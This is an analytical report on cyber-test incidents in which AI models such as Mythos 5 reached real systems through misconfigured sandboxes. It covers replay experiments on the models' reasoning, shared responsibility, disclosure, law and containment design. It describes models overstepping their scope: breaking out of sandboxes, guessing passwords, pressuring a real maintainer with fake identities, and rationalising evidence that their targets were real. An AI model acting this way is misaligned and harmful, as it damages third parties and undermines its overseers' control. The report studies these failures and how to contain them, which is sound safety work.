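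Irregular and Google both blamed the test environment. Irregular stressed that no model had broken out of a sandbox, and Google stressed that Gemini had stopped by itself.

An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) gave a slightly different account, saying that the sandbox had internet access to give evaluators a realistic picture of what the models could do, and that the companies had not fully coordinated with each other. If so, somebody may have opened the connection deliberately while others assumed it was closed, though the models would have been in the same situation as if it had been opened by mistake.

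A more sceptical view is that these incidents were ordinary IT errors and had little to do with AI. Amazon made a similar argument about its December 2025 disruption. The argument partly fits the namesake exercise at Irregular, because an ordinary scanning program that looked up the fictional company's name could also have contacted the real site. But a scanner that cannot register a software package reports an error and stops, whereas Mythos 5 kept looking for a way around the obstacle.

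### Staying on task

Anthropic's first premise held up in its own September assessment, which found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence.

This rules out one kind of misalignment, in which a model secretly works towards something its operators don't want, but it doesn't rule out recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a readiness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. A model can be reckless while pursuing only its assigned task. Anthropic considers some of Mythos 5's steps, such as its search for cryptocurrency, unlikely to belong to a capture-the-flag exercise, and it had already conceded in July that how far the model went was not ideal.

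In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, which raises the same problem. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic found that the model had stayed focused on its task throughout, and called its use of fake identities a severe form of dishonesty that the company had not seen in any internal evaluation.

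### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

The second premise is about what the models believed, and in July the main evidence for it was their written reasoning. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for a website's identity, and partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine.

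For the September assessment, Anthropic showed each reply the model had received from its tools to a fresh instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh instances judged 79% of the replies to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly treated the replies as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the reply as part of the simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether it was real 27% of the time.

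The comparison shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but the gap overstates the bias because the fresh instances did not have the earlier context. That context included the prompt's claim that there was no internet access, and a careful reasoner who had read it would be more doubtful about a realistic website. That doubt should fade as more realistic replies arrive. In the invented example in the previous section, an agent with such a prompt put the chance that a website was real at 34% after one reply. If the real internet were twice as likely as an imitation to produce each further reply, five more would raise the chance to about 94%. The replies aren't fully independent, since a very good imitation would produce all five, but a reasoner who becomes more certain of the simulation as they accumulate is making a mistake.

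The researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, at around action 1,400. It then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of an overlong transcript with a summary. This jump is consistent with the accumulated transcript influencing the answers, although an earlier compaction had the opposite effect.

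The model's answers also contradicted one another. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic describes this effect as not large, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

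The internal research model went wrong more mildly. While testing whether the internet was real, in its reasoning the model treated 31% of the evidence as suggesting that it was, whereas a fresh instance judged 66% of the same evidence that way. Some of the evidence, such as implausibly fast replies, did suggest that the internet was not real. When questioned afterwards, the model always admitted at least some bias.

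The other two models don't fit the second premise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real and assumed it had permission to attack it. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and 87% of its reasoning passages described the attacks as aimed at equipment that belonged to the exercise. Both models had a false belief about what the exercise included, which the prompts had left open.

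Anthropic now writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It says the models showed biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions. Anthropic also tried to compare the models' statements with their internal activity, using a tool that translates this activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the tool produced some sign of "this is real". The tool can invent things, and Anthropic considers the result weak and inconclusive.

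### Whether the belief made a difference

If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the internet for a simulation, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from two points, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited the output before each point to make the environment look more real or more artificial, for instance with genuine or fake certificate details.

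The edits changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. At the later point, signs of reality made the model more likely to note that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, whichever edit it saw. In one replay, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after describing the registry as either the real one or a very complete simulation.

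A single unambiguous line had a much stronger effect. When the output stated that the machine was live on the public internet and not a copy, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the July explanation was partly right, because Mythos 5 did avoid a target it knew for certain was real. But a strong possibility of harming strangers didn't stop it, and most people would expect a careful tester to stop well before being certain that the target was real.

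The internal research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging fact in the July account, but the model rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the run. In replays that began at the moment of recognition and lasted up to ten actions, it backed away in only 5.5% of attempts. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The model's beliefs clearly mattered, since it always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one.

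The British tests provide a useful check because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not falsely told them they were offline. Mythos 5 still described the real people it targeted as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of the model's earlier work at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, inserted up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was live, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

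After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a further section to the summary, headed "DO NOT ATTACK", stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The researchers acknowledge that such an instruction would normally appear in the prompt, not in a summary. It is also unusual for a summary to forbid what the model is already doing.

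The researchers also examined how the model justified itself. It often inferred, for example, that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion at least sometimes.

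According to Infobae, early warnings were more effective in Anthropic's separate replays of the same attack. The model started the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when a warning in its notes, placed there before the attack began, said that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real. The effect of the early warning is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that 16 edits made no difference, since those edits also came before the code was submitted. The model had probably already settled on its plan when AISI's replays began, though the wording of the edits may also have mattered.

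### The replication

Replays start from a transcript in which something has already gone wrong. To see how often models would go wrong from the beginning, Anthropic built the simulated exercise with no solution in scope. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third.

In those runs, Mythos 5 never did severe harm while writing that both the infrastructure and the people it met were real. In 76% of the runs where it did severe harm, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models also acted harmfully only when they had described the environment as a simulation.

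But the environment was a simulation, and a model may notice this, for example because the messages from supposed humans read as if another AI wrote them. Anthropic says it cannot remove this problem, since a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct, and reaching that conclusion seems to make harmful actions more likely. In that case the test would exaggerate the danger in the real world. It could also understate the danger, because some models behave better when they suspect that someone is testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5, which made no attacks in their replays.

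Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence, even if the model said it was in a simulation. Some models also say this during ordinary use, and the July incident began with such a mistake. The recommendation seems right for deciding how carefully to contain a model, but it is less helpful for estimating how often the model would harm anyone, because testers deliberately create unusual conditions.

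Another of Anthropic's tests used ordinary software and data tasks that the model could not finish without probing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but reports a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also believes that the behaviours in the incidents are unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. This test makes that a little less reassuring because the tasks were ordinary, although they too were impossible to complete within the rules.

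The September assessment also notes that the phrasing of a follow-up question changed the models' answers, and that additional samples from the same few moments add little precision because they resemble one another. Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. These are also the methods that depend on a model reporting honestly why it acted, and the written reasoning had misled the company in July.

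### METR's review

An outside review would be valuable because Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret its incidents, and AISI was investigating an accident in its own tests. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR is to have access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts of the British case.

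According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says such an investigation should establish the conditions and safeguards at the time, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. It should then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and deployment. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and analyse training data. This access would let them repeat the replays that Anthropic's assessment mainly relies on.

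METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents yet. It released two reports in early November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes one of them, which is about how fast Anthropic is developing its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a wider arrangement announced in October lets METR publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Until METR publishes its findings, the case for misalignment in the Irregular incidents rests mainly on Anthropic's own experiments, though their conclusion is easier to believe because it goes against Anthropic's interest.

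### Why "but for the setting" does not settle the matter

The third premise is that a closed network would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic still believes this, and it is very probably true. Lawyers call this reasoning the but-for test, which counts a condition as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

Several conditions can pass the test at once. The publisher in the earlier example lost its whole catalogue because its agent sent a faulty request and the token allowed deletions. The loss required both, so proving that the token was a cause does not rule out the agent's behaviour as a cause too.

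In the Mythos 5 case, the model's behaviour was also a cause, as far as anyone can tell from replays. Anthropic gave Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, and neither went ahead with the plan on its next turn in any replay. A different model on the same open network would quite possibly have published nothing.

When an incident has several necessary conditions, people often blame the abnormal one. Investigators of a house fire blame faulty wiring rather than oxygen, because oxygen is always there. In July, Anthropic treated the open connection as abnormal and the model's persistence as normal, because such exercises demand it. The September findings make that view harder to hold, because the company also had not expected its model to explain away so much evidence. In the British case, the connection was working as planned, so the model's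 behaviour was the more surprising condition. The attack on Hugging Face showed that an open connection isn't always necessary.

Anthropic held in September that a configuration error was the "proximate cause", the one closest to the harm, and that it exposed a second failure in the model. This description is reasonable, but "proximate" shouldn't suggest that the configuration error mattered more. Someone left the connection open before the runs began, so the model's later choices were closer to the damage, at least in time.

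It may be more useful to treat the two conditions as factors in a product, which doesn't require deciding which one is the real cause. Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs, 5% of them have an open connection by mistake, and one in 500 of those ends in an intrusion. The developer should then expect ten intrusions. Checks that caught nine out of ten open connections would reduce this to one. A model that overstepped 60% less often, about the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the replication, would reduce it to four. Doing both would reduce it to 0.4. All of these figures except the 60% are invented.

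### Different models under the same settings

Models behave differently under the same setting, so the setting is not the whole explanation. Anthropic had several models take over from the incident transcripts just before a harmful step and recorded whether they went ahead on the next turn. The percentages are approximate.

| Transcript | Model from the incident did not go ahead | Opus 5 did not go ahead | Mythos 5.1 did not go ahead |
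|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model attacks neighbours | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a namesake | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The transcript and tools were identical within each row of the table, so the differences must come from the models. However, a single case is not enough to rank them. Opus 5 has a perfect record in the first row but almost always went ahead in the second, so its caution seems to depend on the kind of situation. A developer who had tested only the first case would have thought the problem was solved. Each model was also continuing a run that was not its own for just one turn, which may not predict how it would behave over thousands of its own turns.

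Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the British attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued the attack while saying, when asked, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an extreme case of a more general weakness.

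Counts from the original incidents are much weaker evidence than these experiments because the runs were linked. Opus 4.7 made four intrusions in Irregular's namesake exercise, but all four came from the same open connection and the same matching name, so they are closer to one accident than to four independent ones.

The counts from AISI are less convincing than they first look, because these runs were linked too, with agents reusing one another's accounts. Nine of 43 runs went bad for Mythos 5, and none of 44 did for five other models. If the choice of model made no difference and the nine bad runs were scattered at random over these 87, the chance that all of them would fall to Mythos 5 is about one in 900. But if only three runs had gone wrong independently and the rest had followed their lead, the chance that all three would fall to Mythos 5 is about 12%, so the result could easily be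 luck. The number three is invented to illustrate how much links between runs can weaken the evidence.

The suggestion made in July that newer models respond better was based on even less evidence: a single run in which one model stopped. That run turned out to be unusual, but the later tests, which included hundreds of simulated runs, do support some improvement between Mythos 5 and its successors.

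### Remedies

If the misconfigured setting caused the incident, the model is roughly what its developer thought it was, and the remedy is to close the network and confirm before each run that it is closed. The incident would be no reason to retrain the model or delay its release. If the cause was misalignment, the open connection accidentally revealed a problem with the model that the developer's pre-release tests had missed, and closing the connection would not fix that problem.

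If the model's behaviour is the cause, the first thing to examine is its training. Anthropic found no single root cause for biased reasoning but found that training could reduce it. It compared the final Mythos 5 with a version that had received more training on respecting limits, including impossible tasks in which the model was rewarded for stopping. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the final model averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning and the version with more of this training averaged about 2.8. The test used 12 simulated scenarios, so the exact difference is uncertain.

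Some of the relevant training faults are themselves errors in settings. Flaws in a small group of Mythos 5's training tasks, which used imitation websites and applications, made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes responded by guessing large numbers of passwords or resetting other accounts, and justified this by saying, correctly, that the site was only simulated. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training and became less frequent as training went on, so they don't explain the incident by themselves. But Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

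An experiment by Anthropic gives firmer evidence that faulty training environments can produce bad behaviour. The company trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. That model carried out a simulated attack on Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while no production model did so. Its exposure to such environments was extreme, and the company did not claim that cheating in training was the only source of its incidents. During a freeze in April, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as rewarded cheating, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and it reinstated them only after fixing them. A developer that takes the misalignment diagnosis seriously therefore has to check the settings of the environments used to train a model as well as those that contain it.

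Containment is needed whether the setting or the model's behaviour is the cause. AISI (2026), in a post about failures of alignment, writes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". A developer needs a closed network in case of accidents even if it trusts its model, and more so if it does not. Under either diagnosis, developers also have reason to state the scope in the prompt and remove impossible tasks, since these changes correct the set-up and remove an occasion for bad reasoning.

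The two diagnoses have different practical implications when an agent needs access that it might misuse. A coding agent has to publish code and a research agent has to contact unfamiliar websites, so their operators can restrict the connection but can't remove it. The operational diagnosis gives operators little guidance beyond that. If the September assessment is right, they also need to know how the model behaves when it is unsure whether a target is real or whether it has permission, and they can't learn this from a correct network setting.

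## Who answers for a setting that several organisations share

In Irregular's tests, Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, and Irregular supplied the simulated network and the machines on it. When a shared setup like this fails, it helps to ask separately who misconfigured it, who could have checked it, who has to tell the people affected and who has to pay. A contractor may have made an error that its customer could easily have found, and the victim may hear about it from either or neither.

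### Making the setting and checking it

Irregular built the environment, so the open connection was most directly its mistake. Semafor reports that the developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular, and OpenAI, as quoted in Willison (2026), blamed the testing environment. Anthropic also described a misconfiguration but traced the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests the two companies may have had different plans.

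Sabin again cites the unnamed source who described poor coordination between the companies, and adds that such evaluations typically had internet access. If so, Irregular's network and Anthropic's prompt may each have been what its maker intended. But Irregular describes the access as unintentional, which sounds more like an ordinary mistake.

The definition of a misconfiguration depends on what the people responsible intended, so it is hard to apply when two responsible organisations intend different things. It seems sensible to count access as intended only if both meant the agent to have it. By that rule the open connection was a misconfiguration in either version, though in the source's version the companies could have found it by comparing their plans, without checking a firewall.

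Both companies could have caught the error. Anthropic lists three measures that would have helped: testing every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs during the runs, and reading transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Irregular was better placed to test the routes, because it could inspect the network and the target machines. Anthropic had the transcripts, and it found three incidents within a day of starting its search. The earliest was in April, so a similar search that month might have prevented the later ones, including Google's in May.

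Sharing a duty to check can be worse than giving it to one company. Suppose a check finds 90% of open connections, but two companies share the duty and each checks only one environment in five because it assumes the other is checking. If they choose environments independently, together they will find about 33% of the open connections. One company that always checked would find 90%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a contract should name who tests the network before each run.

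Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this approach to blameless postmortems, an engineering practice of looking for the causes of a failure without assigning fault. This is a good rule for repairs, because a developer that follows it will check the network even if its contractor has promised to. Following the rule doesn't settle who was at fault, and it is not an admission of legal liability.

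Customers also need a way to find out about errors afterwards. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that contracts for AI testing cover the particular engagement but not the evaluator's underlying infrastructure. If the evaluator discovers a wrong setting three months later, the customer may have no way to learn whether its own runs were affected. The commentary recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt" showing which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed, modelled on the records companies keep when they change live software.

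### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular wrote in its August post that all the later disclosures referred to the same underlying issue one customer had disclosed on 30 July, and were "not materially separate incidents". It added that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic's 30 July disclosure describes three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because Irregular may have been referring only to the cases that involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. These were the cases at OpenAI and Google and one of Anthropic's. If so, Irregular's post leaves out the package that Mythos 5 published and the attack on a neighbour in the cloud, neither of which depended on that scenario. An open connection was a cause of all the cases, but each intrusion had its own victim.

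Woodward, the computer scientist who found three incompatible explanations for the matching name, raised much the same objection in comments to The Record. He also thought Irregular's phrase "single scenario" contradicted its later remark that internet access was related to many incidents at several organisations. This criticism is less convincing, because the remark is about standards for internet access in general and could also refer to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and AISI's tests.

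Woodward's complaint about verification is harder to answer. The post gives no total number of incidents, no dates for the fixes and no names of the people responsible for them, so he concluded that an outsider could not prove anything in it wrong. Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of any *customer's* systems. Woodward thought this true statement might mislead readers, because the victims were not Irregular's customers.

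Two security executives were blunter. Zack Korman of the company Embroidery called the post "full of excuses", and Justin Elze of TrustedSec said that monitoring such tests was essentially the job Irregular was supposed to be doing. Irregular had argued that monitoring is unusually hard here because a model in a hacking exercise constantly produces suspicious activity, and ordinary alarms flag nearly all of it. That difficulty is real, but checking whether a supposedly sealed network can reach the internet doesn't require recognising a bad action.

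The Record also reported that the post did not say whether Irregular's victims had been told. The published post says in two places that the company ensured they were, so either Irregular added those statements later or The Record overlooked them.

Irregular may have been vague about numbers because an exact count would have revealed that some incidents were still undisclosed. It had told Google about the Gemini incidents in late July, and Google had not made them public when Irregular's post appeared. The post's summary claims that Irregular waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but a later passage says only that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Only the second statement fits what Google has since confirmed.

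Irregular did not answer The Record's questions about the post. In September its spokesperson told Sabin that the company had resolved all known issues weeks earlier, which doesn't address the criticisms. The company planned a larger white paper with its updated practices, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, but does not appear to have published it by early December.

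### Telling the victims and telling the public

A victim needs to know about an intrusion quickly, because it cannot replace stolen passwords until it learns that somebody has them. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion. Whichever company discovers an intrusion should make sure the victim hears of it at once, even if the developer and the contractor still disagree about the cause. Anthropic contacted the victims directly three days after finding the incidents, although the environment was Irregular's. It had not reached one of the three when it published its account.

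Telling the public is a separate decision, and the organisations made it very differently.

| Organisation | Learned of the incident | Told the public | Form of the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 28 July | 4 August | Blog post and technical report |
| Anthropic, first three cases | 24 July | 30 July | Dated account of each case |
| OpenAI, Irregular case | 29 July | 4 August | Short account |
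| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 August | Spokesperson's statement |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | Statement after a newspaper asked |

AISI's disclosure was the most complete. Its 35-page technical report discusses five factors that may have contributed to the incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute cut off all its users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it detected the activity. A spokesperson told The Record that AISI had notified the people and platforms affected. AISI's task was easier than the companies' in one respect, because it had chosen the network access, run the tests and kept the records itself, and did not have to wait for a contractor or customer.

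According to Gulf News, Google's reason for staying silent was that the incidents had done no damage. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google maintained the three companies had suffered no harm and Gemini's behaviour was not misalignment. Google had informed the victims, and by August the public already knew from other developers how such an accident could happen.

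But the company that judged there was "no harm" was the one whose model had guessed a password to get in. Public disclosure also helps people other than the victims. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and that search uncovered the problem at Irregular. If OpenAI had waited until a newspaper asked, the connection might have stayed open for months longer.

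The security company Manifold has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. AISI disclosed its case about 10 days after the first action, and Google took between 110 and 140 days. Anthropic took more than seven months to disclose the early Opus 4.6 case, but didn't know about it for most of that time. The 70-day figure therefore combines slow detection with slow disclosure, and better monitoring would shorten it as much as greater openness would.

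The law requires little of this reporting. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions of such incidents generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A model that copies a database without damaging anything may well not meet them.

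A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Two members of Congress introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As worded, it would not apply to that attack or to any of the Irregular cases.

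Voluntary guidance from three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, fits these incidents better. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance, published on 16 October 2026, defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly. The actions need not cause damage, and one example is an agent exploiting a weakness caused by human error. The guidance also defines near misses. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for a shared international record of control incidents and near misses, because a developer, a foreign evaluator and a cloud provider may all be using the same system, and a failure that one of them finds may matter to the others.

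### Unauthorised access that nobody intended

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), carries criminal penalties and lets victims sue. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. An engineer who knowingly broke into the namesake company's website by hand would have committed a crime. When a model does the same thing over a connection that everyone believed was closed, it is hard to identify anyone who intended the access.

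On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the first appeal on how the law applies to agents. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant that shops for users inside a web browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the assistant was a tool and not a person. The user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's site, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The judges stressed that they were not creating a general regime for AI agents, and the law firm Shumaker notes that they set no universal rule for attributing an agent's actions to someone.

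In the Irregular cases, unlike Amazon's, the test machines connected to the victims directly, with no user's browser in between. Amazon's case was decided on that point, and Ropes & Gray thinks that a direct connection may lead to a different result. A court might find that Irregular's computers sent the requests, even though a developer's model composed them. The plaintiff would still have to show that Irregular meant to access the victim's system.

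Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a way around this problem in *AI Gone Rogue*. One clause of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that a company could be reckless under this clause if it disables a capable model's safeguards but leaves it some connection to outside networks. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

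The argument has a gap for misconfigurations, because the clause as quoted requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless. Morris released his program on purpose, whereas neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. The theory fits deliberately connecting an agent to the internet better than doing so by accident, so an unsafe choice may carry more legal risk than a misconfiguration that does the same damage.

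Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) likewise considers criminal intent hardest to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Intent could be easier to prove if the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions. Courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the facts as having known them. The developers had already switched off some safeguards in Irregular's tests, and since the summer of 2026 no evaluator can plausibly claim it had no warning. A second accident of the same kind would therefore be harder to defend than the first.

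Both firms advise companies to record who approved an agent's permissions and why. Such alerts are partly advertising. One uses the phrase "plausible theory", which is not a prediction that a court will agree. Part of Alston & Bird's analysis was also soon out of date, because it drew on an injunction against Perplexity that the Ninth Circuit overturned five days later.

Civil claims outside the CFAA may be more promising for a victim. According to Alston & Bird, California recently barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability solely because the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of its case, including that the defendant did something wrong. That depends on who made the setting and who could have checked it, and the evidence on both is in the developer's and contractor's records.

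### Proposals to make developers pay

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

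The SAFE AI Act is still only a proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026 and were still seeking comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In early December, Transformer described it as a discussion draft and reported that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Jacobs cited models that break out of test environments and hack other companies as one reason for the bill.

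Such a rule would remove the hardest part of a lawsuit for the company whose website Opus 4.7 attacked. The company would not have to prove that anyone intended the access or find out which of two companies had left the connection open. It could claim from the developer, which could then try to recover the money from its contractor under their contract. There is a good case for having developers bear the cost first, because they choose their contractors and can insist on checks.

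A rule like this could also have unwelcome effects. A contractor that expects its customer to pay has less reason to test its own network, unless the contract makes it share the loss. A developer that is liable for accidents at an outside evaluator may prefer to run its tests in-house, where it controls every setting but nobody independent sees the results.

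## Designs that limit what a wrong setting can do

A developer that may have to pay for its agents' accidents has good reason to build systems in which one wrong setting does little damage. People will keep setting things wrong, and agents are good at finding these mistakes. According to National Law Review, NIST and two other US agencies tell developers in their October 2026 guidance to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

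In August, Anthropic admitted that its tests at Irregular had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. Sandboxing guidelines from the AI Security Institute (AISI) help explain why one strong layer isn't enough. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: which tools a model can use, whether it can break out into the machine that hosts it, and which systems it can contact over a network. In AISI's own incident, the virtual machines kept the agents out of the institute's other systems but didn't protect strangers on GitHub, because the network was open.

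### Blocking traffic by default

A default-deny firewall blocks everything except a list of permitted sites. If an operator forgets to list a site the agent needs, the agent's work is interrupted and somebody complains the same day. If the firewall instead allows everything except a list of blocked sites, a dangerous site the operator forgets stays open to the agent, and probably nobody notices. People make mistakes under either rule, but an omission under default-deny usually delays work rather than exposing someone else's server.

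The block has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent with a command line can often change settings on its own machine, including the firewall's. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder describes a proposed scale for grading limits on agents. A limit scores one point if a program can ignore it, such as a setting to send traffic through a proxy. It scores two if the program can't bypass it but an operator can reconfigure it, and three if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. The top score of four is for "structural" limits. The scale measures how firmly a limit holds, so a rule with the wrong address in it could still score well.

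Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The test environment may contact only the model's API, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models with no live internet access.

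A firewall has to surround everything the agent might take over, which in a hacking exercise means the whole simulated network. In two of Anthropic's four cases, the model went out through the machines it was attacking, so a block around only its own machine would not have been enough.

There is some direct evidence that blocking outbound connections works. OpenAI reports that on 9 July 2026 an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out by exploiting a software service that the controls allowed it to contact. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe what can happen without a block. They tested two commercial agent products for IBM in 2025 and were able to connect from inside the first product's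 container to their own server. They found no outbound restrictions in the second.

The drawback of default-deny is that a person has to handle a request for each legitimate use of the network. A team that gets a dozen such requests a day will be tempted to open the firewall "for now", so default-deny works best for agents with predictable needs.

### Limiting actions as well as destinations

Kimi K3 found its benchmark's answers on GitHub because a rule that permits a site permits everything on it. A narrower rule would also name the part of the site, the action and the quantity. For the publisher's agent, it might read, "Change the description field of the 40 new books, at most 200 times a day." A gateway outside the sandbox can check each request against such a rule. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic to do this, which exposes everything the agent sends, so the operator has to guard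 the gateway as carefully as the data.

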